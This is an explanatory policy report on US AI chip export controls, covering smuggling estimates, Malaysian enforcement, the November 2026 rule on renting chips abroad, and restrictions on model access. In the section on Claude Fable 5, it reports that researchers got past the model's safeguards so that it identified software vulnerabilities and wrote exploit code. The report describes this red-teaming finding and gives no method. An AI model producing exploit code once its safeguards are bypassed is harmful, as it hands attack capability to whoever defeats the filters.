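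Prosecutors in Singapore have charged a fifth person, a company director accused of consenting to fraud in the purchase of 917 servers, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). The others face charges including fraud, money laundering and fraudulent trading, according to Tan's *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* (2026). By July, the authorities had also seized S$56 million in assets. The chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in Southeast Asia, is also accused of running a smuggling operation in Singapore and has pleaded not guilty.

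The guilty pleas prove that smuggling happened but not how much, because most of the chips in the public record come from cases that no court has decided.

### Malaysia's permits and the question of who is Chinese

Since 2025, Malaysia has required a permit for shipments of US-origin AI chips. It adopted the rule under US pressure, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Malaysian customs can enforce the permit rule under Malaysian law, without having to decide whether a shipment broke American law.

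On 15 October 2026, Malaysian officials used the permit rule to stop 30 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport whose papers described them as electric components. If each server held eight chips, the usual number, the seizure stopped 240 chips. Officials haven't named the chipmaker, the buyer or the destination (Popular AI, 2026, *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers*), so it isn't publicly known whether the servers were going to China. Malaysia appears not to have prosecuted anyone over AI chips yet, and a permit rule catches smugglers only if someone inspects their shipments.

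BIS's guidance of May 2026 confirmed that the licence rule for Chinese-owned buyers also applies outside China. In January, BIS had said it would presume denial of licences for these buyers, even as it eased its policy for some chips going to China itself. As a result, a Chinese company can get a case-by-case review for an H200 shipped to Shanghai, while its subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur can expect a refusal. The likely reason is that direct shipments undergo American testing and count against a cap.

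The guidance does little about a company that is Singaporean on paper. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. Reporters who visited Megaspeed's Singapore office in 2025 found two employees and heard that most of the directors were in China. The rule applies to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent, and none of this establishes that Megaspeed has either. A front company that lies about its owners avoids the rule until somebody investigates.

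### How many chips get through?

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate compares chips by their computing power at 8-bit speed, so a newer chip counts as more than one H100.

The estimate combines two methods. The first starts from the public allegations, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduces this total for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, then scales it up for undetected smuggling. It assumes that investigators and reporters have found about a quarter of the smuggled chips, but allows for anything from 10% to 80%. This gives a median of 530,000.

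The second method starts with dealers in China. It multiplies their estimated number in 2024 (38 to 150) by annual sales per dealer (about 200 to 12,000 chips), then adds an estimate for buyers who import without a dealer. The median estimate is 700,000 chips, with an even wider range than the first method's.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
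| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

The estimates from CNAS, a Washington think tank, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, and Epoch AI are only partly independent of one another. ChinaTalk projected the CNAS estimate forward, and Epoch AI used the CNAS approach in its dealer model. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, all three estimates are off in the same direction.

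Customs data provide a more independent check. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. At the prices in Epoch AI's list of cases, the $3.2 billion gap would buy roughly 130,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the gap may come from differences in how the two countries classify goods, and some of the servers may contain no AI chips. But the estimate also leaves out chips that reach China through other countries.

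Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) give a higher figure in *No Red Flags*. They say their data show that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. The Super Micro servers held about 80,000 chips and needed over 100 megawatts. At the same power per chip, 1.5 gigawatts would be roughly a million chips.

### Is that a large leak?

It is large for China. Epoch AI puts the publicly alleged diversions at a quarter of the computing power that China imported legally or made itself, which implies a legal and domestic total of around 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The smuggled share then depends on which estimate is right:

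| Smuggled by end of 2025 | Share of all AI computing power in China |
|---|---|
| 290,000 | 19% |
| 660,000 | 35% |
| 1.6 million | 57% |

Legal imports make up a good part of the 1.2 million. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the earlier controls, accounts for about 220,000 H100-equivalents. Domestic output is harder to measure. Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, puts Chinese makers' share of China's AI server market at 41% in 2025 and Nvidia's at 55%, down from about 95% in 2022. These shares are a poor measure of computing power, since a Chinese server may do less work than an Nvidia one.

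In Epoch AI's central estimate, the chips diverted to China make up only about 3% of the global stock, or roughly what the American developer xAI had at the time. So the controls have kept China far short of what it could otherwise have bought, though gaps in them may have increased its supply by half. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### The January 2026 rule

The United States also supplies China openly. Since 15 January 2026, BIS has reviewed some applications to sell AI chips to China case by case instead of presuming denial. To qualify, a chip must be under the rule's limits on TPP and memory bandwidth, as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X are. It must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so a new chip designed to fit under the limits wouldn't qualify.

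The exporter has to certify several things:

- Sales to China won't delay any American order or use foundry capacity needed for American customers.
- Shipments to China and Macau will stay within the cap of half the US volume.
- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States will test the chips there before export. It may test a sample from each batch.
- The Chinese recipient will check its own customers and keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely.

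The application must also list any remote users who are based in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or have a parent company there. Only exports from the United States qualify. A chip made in Taiwan therefore has to go to the United States first, and the US government charges a 25% tariff on H200s, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the policy by November 2026. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100, so this is about 6% of Epoch AI's central figure for smuggling. The cap is very unlikely to be limiting sales, since it allows 40,000 chips once Nvidia has shipped 80,000 to American customers. Beijing may be partly responsible, as it restricted imports of the H20 after Washington lifted its ban on that chip in July 2025.

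### Can the leading country be the weakest link?

The United States has chosen to let China buy chips at the level of the H200. Dutch and Japanese equipment controls make it harder for China to produce chips of this quality. If China can buy them from Nvidia, those controls protect less, but Dutch and Japanese companies still lose sales.

Supporters of licensed chip sales to China can argue that they reduce smuggling. Epoch AI says that demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall after the US allowed H20 sales again, though it is unclear whether that lasted. A licensed chip also comes with a named recipient and a list of remote users, unlike a smuggled one. And each sale Nvidia wins deprives Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers of revenue they could spend on their next generation of chips.

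These arguments are weaker in practice. Smugglers' customers most want Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the rule doesn't cover, so legal H200s replace only part of the smuggling trade. China can protect its own chipmakers by limiting imports whenever it likes. The customer checks also rely heavily on what buyers say about themselves. According to Mills, the Commerce Department approved H200 sales to a firm whose Beijing office appeared vacant and whose owners had links to a fund on the department's own blacklist.

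US policy also damages trust among allies. Chatham House calls the policy inconsistent and says that partners such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan need a stable position to follow. As in the assurance game, an ally that wants joint controls may still hold back if it doubts its partner, and the United States is easy to doubt when it scraps one rule, eases another and may tighten both next year. At 40,000 chips, the damage to trust may matter more than the computing power, but that would change if sales approached the cap.

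Some of the weakness is unintended and lies within the United States. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* identified two Chinese-owned firms in California among Nvidia's customers. A sale inside the United States isn't an export, so it generally needs no export licence. Some of these US-based, Chinese-owned companies later leased or sold chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). This doesn't prove smuggling, but it means a chip can start on a route to China without any foreign government making a mistake.

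### Do efficiency gains make the chips matter less?

Chatham House thinks the approach focuses too much on hardware, because developers can also improve a model with better algorithms, better design and cheaper ways of running it. It cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a highly competitive model priced far below those of its American rivals. It grants that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but says those companies are adapting.

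Efficiency gains multiply whatever chips a developer has, so a developer with more chips can keep its lead. Suppose one company has 100,000 chips, its rival has a million, and a new method halves the computing needed to train a model. If both learn the method, the first can do what used to take 200,000 chips and the rival can do what used to take two million, so the rival is still ten times ahead. Some Chinese buyers pay double for chips, which suggests that chips still matter to them. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models, although chips rented abroad could leave the same traces.

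Chatham House has a stronger argument if the aim is to keep China from building a model with a particular capability, such as helping to design a weapon. If that takes 100,000 chips today and better methods halve the number needed every year, it will take 12,500 in three years, which is fewer than the legal H200 sales have already supplied.

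## How does renting computing power abroad get around chip controls?

The smuggling estimates leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A Chinese company can train a model on rented servers in the Malaysian state of Johor and then download the weights, without the chips ever leaving Malaysia.

### Why renting was not exporting

US export law regulates the movement of hardware, software and technical know-how. In a January 2009 opinion, BIS said its regulations didn't cover providing computing capacity over a network, and it took the same view in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also took the view that a company letting foreigners use a program on its American server was not exporting the program, provided they couldn't download it and received no controlled technology.

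BIS adopted this position more than a decade before it put AI chips on the control list, and the chip rules did not change it. The licence rule covered Chinese-owned buyers, but Nvidia generally needed no licence to ship H100s to a Malaysian-owned operator whose biggest customer was a Chinese company.

The law did cover some rentals. In May 2025 BIS warned that a supplier might need a licence if it knew that a data centre would use its chips to train models for Chinese companies and that those models would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A supplier rarely knows that much about a customer's model, and the warning did not affect ordinary commercial training.

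### Which rentals are known?

Reporters have documented a few large rentals. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur that March with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, which would be about 2,400 chips at the usual eight per server.

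In November 2025 the same newspaper traced 32 racks of servers, containing about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, to a data centre in Jakarta. The Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought the servers for about $100 million, and the customer was INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai.

The largest of these cases is in Japan. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that the Chinese internet company Tencent had gained access, through an intermediary, to much of the Japanese company Datasection's stock of about 15,000 Blackwell chips. Japan also restricts exports of chipmaking machines, so the case shows that a country can have strict controls at one step of the supply chain while leaving another step open.

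All three rentals appear to have been legal at the time. Together they involve about 20,000 chips, far fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed imported for its own rental business.

Nobody has published a reliable total for how much computing power is rented abroad to get around chip controls. BIS gave no estimate when it announced its new rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). The best indirect figure comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which tracks $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or operators have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Assuming a price of $2 an hour per H100 and a three-year term, that sum would rent roughly 240,000 H100s. Some of the business may have stalled for other reasons, but the figure suggests that planned rentals were not trivial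 compared with the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had delivered by the end of 2025.

### Earlier US attempts to close the gap

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those that trained certain large AI models. The government would have learned who was renting computing power, but the rentals would have remained legal. The proposal covered American companies and their foreign resellers, but not independent foreign operators, such as one in Johor. The department had not finalised it when President Biden left office.

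The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have put the duty on the buyer of the chips. It would have eased shipments among the United States and close partners such as Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. In return, some buyers would have had to certify that they would not transfer the chips outside that group. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, notes that this promise also covered renting out access. For shipments totalling more than 253,000,000 TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, BIS would have had to receive the certificate before the first chip shipped.

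The Remote Access Security Act would change the underlying law by giving BIS explicit power to control remote access to an item in the same way as its export. BIS would decide how to use that power. The House passed one version of the bill in 2024 and another in January 2026, the second by 369 votes to 22. Wiley's account of the law before November 2026 indicates that the old position on cloud computing still held when BIS wrote its own rule.

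### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS issued an interim final rule, a type that takes effect before the public comments on it. The rule has applied since 19 November 2026, and the comment period closes on 19 January 2027. Its most important part is a new section of the export regulations, 744.24.

Section 744.24 controls the supply of chips and does not treat renting out computing power as an export. A company needs a licence to export or re-export AI chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if it knows that a data centre will use them to give certain customers a "significant volume" of computing power, meaning more than 12,000,000 TPP. Those customers are companies that are headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country such as China, or whose ultimate parent is. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls this requirement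 a logical extension of the agency's rule on selling chips to the same companies.

"Knowledge" in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller can't protect itself by refusing to ask. BIS expects data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including any indirect ownership or control from China. The rule also covers indirect access, so it would still apply to a rental through an intermediary like the one in the Tencent case.

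A data centre may start serving Chinese customers years after it bought its chips. The rule treats that change of use as a transfer, although no hardware moves, and the owner or operator must then get a licence. Morrison Foerster adds that the licence requirement applies to whoever holds the chips, even if they took no part in the original purchase.

A foreign company cannot use the de minimis rule to avoid the controls by building controlled American chips into its own server. The chips are still subject to the controls if anyone in the supply chain knows that the server is going to a covered data centre.

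BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user, because it thinks they pose less of a threat. Chinese retailers and social media companies can therefore keep renting large numbers of chips for that purpose. The same chips can also train language models, so the exemption works only if the operator can tell what its customer is running.

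Data centres that already provided more than the permitted amount have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Those that don't may "face future export restrictions". BIS is threatening to cut off new chips, which is easier than prosecuting over old ones. Morrison Foerster says several of BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier data-centre deals are contestable. If an operator bought its chips when it needed no licence to rent them to Chinese customers, it could argue that it has not exported or transferred anything since.

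A licence is possible because BIS will review these applications case by case. By contrast, it presumes denial when a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia wants to buy the same chips. One reason may be that an operator can switch off a rented chip, while a chip that a Chinese company owns could end up in China.

### How much computing power is 12,000,000 TPP?

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,832, so the limit works out as:

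12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

A data centre could rent out at most 94 ordinary eight-chip servers (752 chips) without a licence. Newer chips reach the limit in smaller numbers. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 of them exceed it. If the Malaysian rental used H100s, it would have been about three times the limit. The Indonesian one would have been about seven times the limit.

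This is a small amount of hardware. At the power use implied by the Super Micro servers, 758 H100s need about one megawatt. Malaysia's 117 approved data centres could together draw up to about 23,500 megawatts, an average of 200 each, according to figures in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026).

The computing power that a Chinese company can rent in one place without a licence is still enough to train a good model slowly. DeepSeek said that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.8 million hours on H800 chips, which have the same processing power as H100s but slower links between them. On 757 H100s, the run would take about five months. That excludes the experiments that come before a final run, and leading models now take far more computing. The limit therefore prevents the company from renting a frontier-scale cluster, but the company could still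 reproduce a strong model from two years ago.

The limit applies to a single data centre or to a group of linked ones. BIS counts data centres as linked if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't stay under the limit by splitting one large cluster between two connected buildings.

It is less clear whose use counts towards the total. BIS describes access for "an entity" with Chinese headquarters, while Morrison Foerster describes access for "companies" and advises operators to consider keeping the computing for such customers separate. If BIS adds all Chinese customers together, a data centre can rent them 757 H100s in total. If it counts each customer separately, ten could rent 7,570 between them. Morrison Foerster suggests that industry use its comments to ask about the counting method.

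### Five countries and a warning to others

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

An exporter doesn't need a country licence if the chips are for a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. It must instead report the shipments every month, as Stan (2026) notes in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. This exclusion doesn't cover renting, so an American cloud company in Johor still needs a licence to serve a large Chinese customer. But it gives American companies an advantage over local operators, which must wait for licences before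 installing the same chips.

| Example | Licence? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A Malaysian operator imports 500 H100s for local customers | Yes | Malaysia is one of the five countries |
| A US cloud company imports 5,000 H100s into Malaysia for American customers | No | US-headquartered companies are excluded, with reporting |
| A Japanese operator buys 2,000 H100s to rent to a Chinese AI company | Yes | More than 12,000,000 TPP |
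| The same operator buys 500 H100s for that purpose | No | Under the limit, if it serves no other Chinese customers |
| The same operator rents 2,000 H100s to a Chinese retailer for product recommendations | No | Recommender exemption |

BIS has also tightened its checks on chips that foreign companies design for themselves. Foundries and packaging companies must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise. They have fewer ways to show this when the designer is based in a country to which AI chip exports require a licence. Without this rule, a Chinese-backed designer in Singapore could have a foundry in Taiwan make the kind of chip it could not buy from Nvidia.

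Finally, BIS says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion. It lists possible responses, none of which rewards a government that helps: import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, a lower status for the country in the US export system, and blacklisting or temporary export bans for the people and companies involved.

### Where can Chinese customers still rent?

The rule applies to the chips wherever they are and doesn't require the many countries that host data centres to agree, so it avoids much of the coordination problem among them. A gap in Japanese or Indian law doesn't by itself defeat the control, because an operator in either country still depends on chips that are subject to US law.

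The most obvious way around the controls is to rent a small number of chips in each of many places. If each of Malaysia's 117 approved data centres rented 757 H100s to Chinese customers, and none were linked, the total would be about 88,600. That is more than twice the number of H200s that had entered China under licence by November. BIS can limit this in the five listed countries by refusing licences for new chips or attaching conditions to those licences, but it has no such check in Japan.

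Scattered chips are much more useful for running models than for training them. A company can send one user's question to Johor and another's to Osaka, but chips that train a large model together must exchange results constantly. If an operator connects its sites well enough to do that, BIS is likely to count them as linked. It is harder to say how BIS would treat a customer that rents from several unconnected operators and coordinates the work itself. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train at home and run their models abroad. That would fit the rule's limits and increase demand for smuggled and licensed chips inside China.

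Hidden ownership is a bigger problem for training, because it could give a Chinese customer access to a whole cluster. In the Malaysian case, the Wall Street Journal found that the Chinese customer had set up a local company with Malaysian directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. The new rule covers such a customer if its ultimate parent is Chinese, but the operator has to find that out and has a commercial reason not to look hard. A start-up that actually moves its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore, with no parent left in China, falls outside the test even if it keeps the same engineers.

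Data centres without American technology are a smaller gap in the controls for now. An operator could use Huawei's chips instead, though BIS has warned that this may break US law because Huawei probably needed American technology to make them. A Chinese company also gains little by renting abroad a chip that it can buy at home. This would change if Chinese factories produced more good chips than Chinese buyers needed.

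The lack of a similar law in allied countries mainly weakens enforcement. BIS can see where an exporter sent its chips, but the operator holds the records of who uses them. A Japanese official has no reason to demand those records if renting to Tencent breaks no Japanese law. BIS can threaten to stop an operator's next shipment, which should worry a large cloud company that buys every new generation of chips. The threat matters much less to a company set up for one purchase and due to close in three years.

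The United States has left a similar gap at home. Section 744.24 applies to exports, re-exports and transfers abroad, so it doesn't cover a chip that an operator buys and installs in Virginia. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department has let Chinese companies use Nvidia hardware in American data centres under both President Biden and President Trump. American authorities can at least inspect a data centre in Virginia and order it to cut off a customer. But the computing power still reaches the company the rule was meant to stop, and a Malaysian operator that loses its Chinese customers to an American competitor has a fair complaint.

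### How have governments and companies reacted?

Malaysia's government told its data centres to comply with the US chip rule. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that the rule would give investors clear direction, but that Malaysia would ask Washington how the licences and the limits on serving third parties would work. He also said Malaysia had yet to receive evidence of tenants re-exporting chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). On 24 November the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, and Malaysia told data centres not to host or serve them.

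On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim set a limit on this cooperation. He told parliament that Malaysia would not accept conditions that stopped companies from China or elsewhere from investing in the country and making chips for their own markets. Malaysia would accept a US demand that American companies export the chips they make there only to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Both positions concern chip production, which the rule on renting doesn't directly affect, but they show that the government is willing to accept American rules for American companies and unwilling to apply them to everyone else.

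Malaysia has a lot to lose, because data centres and cloud computing made up 35% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, and China was one of its largest foreign investors. Shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian company in the sector, fell by as much as 19% on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity signed for in South-East Asia might never be built. A property consultant in Johor was less worried, saying that investors had become more selective but had not left. Operators that already have varied customers should suffer less than those that planned their buildings around Chinese demand.

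Some critics in Washington objected to who wrote the rule. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, told Stan they had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. Its authorship doesn't make the rule wrong, but BIS staff must now answer the questions it leaves open about linked data centres and counting.

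Johari raised a more practical problem in parliament on 1 December, asking how Malaysia could enforce the rule "if we don't even know who are importing these chips". Malaysian regulators and customs officers lack complete records of Nvidia's customers in the country, and Johari asked the United States for a list, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). The new rule should make such a list easier to compile. Licence applications name the buyer, and exporters must report what they ship to American companies, so BIS will soon know where most new chips in Malaysia are going. For chips that arrived before November, BIS would have to ask Nvidia and the server manufacturers for their sales records.

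## Can access to AI models be restricted if other countries offer similar models?

A company that can't buy or rent enough chips to train a model can still use one that somebody else has trained. How far a government can prevent this depends on whether the user gets answers from the model, its weights, or enough answers to train a copy.

### Answers, weights and copies

Someone who uses a model through an app or an API (a programming interface run by the provider) sees only its answers. The weights stay with the developer or with a cloud company that resells the model, and either can close the user's account.

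Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on their own chips, retrain it and remove its safeguards without anyone's permission, and the developer can't take the model back.

Through distillation, a developer can use ordinary access to another company's model to reproduce some of its abilities without obtaining its weights. The developer sends the model a great many questions, discards the poor answers and trains its own model on the rest. Closing the developer's account afterwards doesn't remove those abilities from the new model.

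| Kind of access | Who can restrict it | How another country can reopen it |
|---|---|---|
| Use through an app or API | The developer, its cloud resellers and their governments | A reseller or subsidiary passes on access, or a foreign rival sells a similar model |
| Possession of weights | The developer and its government, until the weights are public | A foreign developer publishes similar weights, or somebody steals closed ones |
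| Distillation | The provider, by spotting and closing accounts | The copier uses accounts opened elsewhere, or learns from a different model |

### Whom do the companies refuse to serve?

OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China in July 2024. Microsoft said at the time that eligible customers in China could still use OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. Eligible customers blocked by one American company could therefore get the same models from another.

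Blocking by location also doesn't stop a Beijing company from using a model through its office in Singapore. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, addressed this in September 2025 with the notice *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*. Under the notice, Anthropic refuses service to any company, wherever it operates, that is more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places where Anthropic doesn't sell, such as China.

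BIS's rule on selling chips to Chinese-owned companies applies to those with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China. Anthropic's test for access to its models is based on share ownership, so it seems to cover a Singapore firm in which two Beijing companies hold 30% each, although neither is its parent. A tariff deal suspended BIS's ownership rule for the Entity List, but such a deal can't suspend Anthropic's test, because it is a contract term.

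Restrictions on access to AI models are hard to enforce. Anthropic also sells Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, which have their own customer records. A Singapore software firm with no Chinese owners can also build Claude into a product that it sells in Shanghai. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes many such indirect routes through internal tools, automated agents and any other system that passes a user's request on to the model.

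As with chips, these differences between providers matter most when their products are similar. A company whose model is well ahead can restrict access to its extra capabilities without its competitors' cooperation.

### ECCN 4E091, the control on weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 gave model weights their own entry on the US control list, Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091. The entry covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). Performing that many operations would take 100,000 H100 chips about a month at 40% of their peak speed. DeepSeek's V3 training run used roughly a twenty-fifth as many operations.

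Companies would have needed a licence to send such weights to any country, with an exception for firms based in certain close partner countries. A matching foreign direct product rule covered some weights produced abroad. BIS also told American cloud companies to be wary when the US subsidiary of a foreign firm trained an advanced model on their servers and wanted the weights.

The entry did not cover API use or published weights. Even if it had kept an American company from installing its best model on a server in a risky country, people there could still have downloaded a Chinese model.

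Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the diffusion rule, but the Commerce Department gave up enforcing it two days earlier. BIS sent a replacement rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that the diffusion rule was still legally in effect (GAO, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). BIS removed 4E091 on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that dealt with rented chips.

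### Nineteen days without Fable 5

When the Commerce Department did restrict a model, it left 4E091 aside and wrote to one company.

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards meant to block dangerous cybersecurity work. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners, who use it to find and fix flaws in software. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

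After the government learned of the Amazon report, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter on Friday 12 June. The letter required the company to get a licence before letting any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 pm and gave no details of the security concern. Fable's users had lost access by about ten that evening, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

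Anthropic cut off all users, including Americans, because the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Its older models stayed available.

Commerce eased the restriction in two steps. In a second letter, on 26 June, it allowed listed "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that this letter did not ease the restriction on Fable. On 30 June Commerce dropped the licence requirement for both models, and Fable became available worldwide again the next day.

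In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security weaknesses, report malicious use to the government and help write standards for later models, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. It also promised government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards. It had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests.

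### Did the directive keep anything from anyone?

Anthropic says several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities in its tests, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from China's Moonshot AI. It also says every model it tested could write the same exploit code. If so, the behaviour in the Amazon report had "foreign availability", because a Chinese company already supplied a model capable of it.

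Anthropic had a strong stake in that finding. But the government published no evidence against it, and according to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

The better argument for the directive is that someone might next have found a way to bypass all of Fable's filters at once. Fable is Mythos 5 behind a set of filters, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. A general bypass would therefore have given every customer a capability that no rival sold. Nobody had found one by the end of June, though Anthropic expects that somebody eventually will. Whether one narrow bypass justified a recall depends on how likely a general one was, and officials had only days to judge that.

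The administration also blamed the company's conduct. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reports that a senior official said Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust. Others suspected a grudge. In February, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military contracts. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Kahn (2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, said he couldn't tell whether the directive was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme caution about security. Foreign governments also had trouble judging the motive, and they had less information.

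### Is using a model an export?

The June letter departed from BIS's earlier view that letting foreigners use software on an American server is not an export. Its legal basis was a power to set interim controls on emerging technology and a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown says the United States had never used those grounds to require a licence for every foreigner.

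US law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, but only if the technology is "released". According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an answer from Fable probably isn't a release, because the user never sees the weights, the design or the source code.

According to the essay, Commerce would probably reply that access to a model amounts to its release, because a rival can use distillation to rebuild the model from enough of its answers. The essay argues that BIS's treatment of ordinary software is a poor precedent for that claim. A skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the regulations don't count giving a foreigner the finished program in the United States as a deemed export.

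A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce dropped the requirement a week later. In November BIS avoided the question of whether it had the power to control rented computing power by controlling the chips instead. It can't do the same for a closed model, because only text crosses the border.

### Whom does a nationality rule catch?

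Anthropic already refused customers in China and other adversary countries. The directive may have cut off some who were hiding their location, but most of the people it newly excluded were citizens of friendly countries. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and British users lost access to the model three days after it launched.

Providers usually know a customer's payment details and rough location but not their nationality, and thousands of people may use a single company account. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns that a company could break an access restriction without noticing, for example if a coding tool used by its staff abroad switches automatically to the newest model.

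Checking passports would also do little against a determined intelligence service, which needs only one American willing to open an account. It would most affect honest foreigners, including many of the researchers who build American models. The AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that the directive would persuade Chinese-born researchers at American labs to go home.

Under the exemption of 26 June, Commerce instead approved named organisations and made them responsible for their own staff, whatever their nationality. Organisations are easier to check than millions of individuals, and they have something to lose if they break the terms. Under this arrangement, an Indian engineer at an approved American power company could use Mythos 5, while a British government analyst could not. The analyst was excluded because of which organisations Commerce chose to list, and Commerce could have extended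 the list to allies.

### How did allies react?

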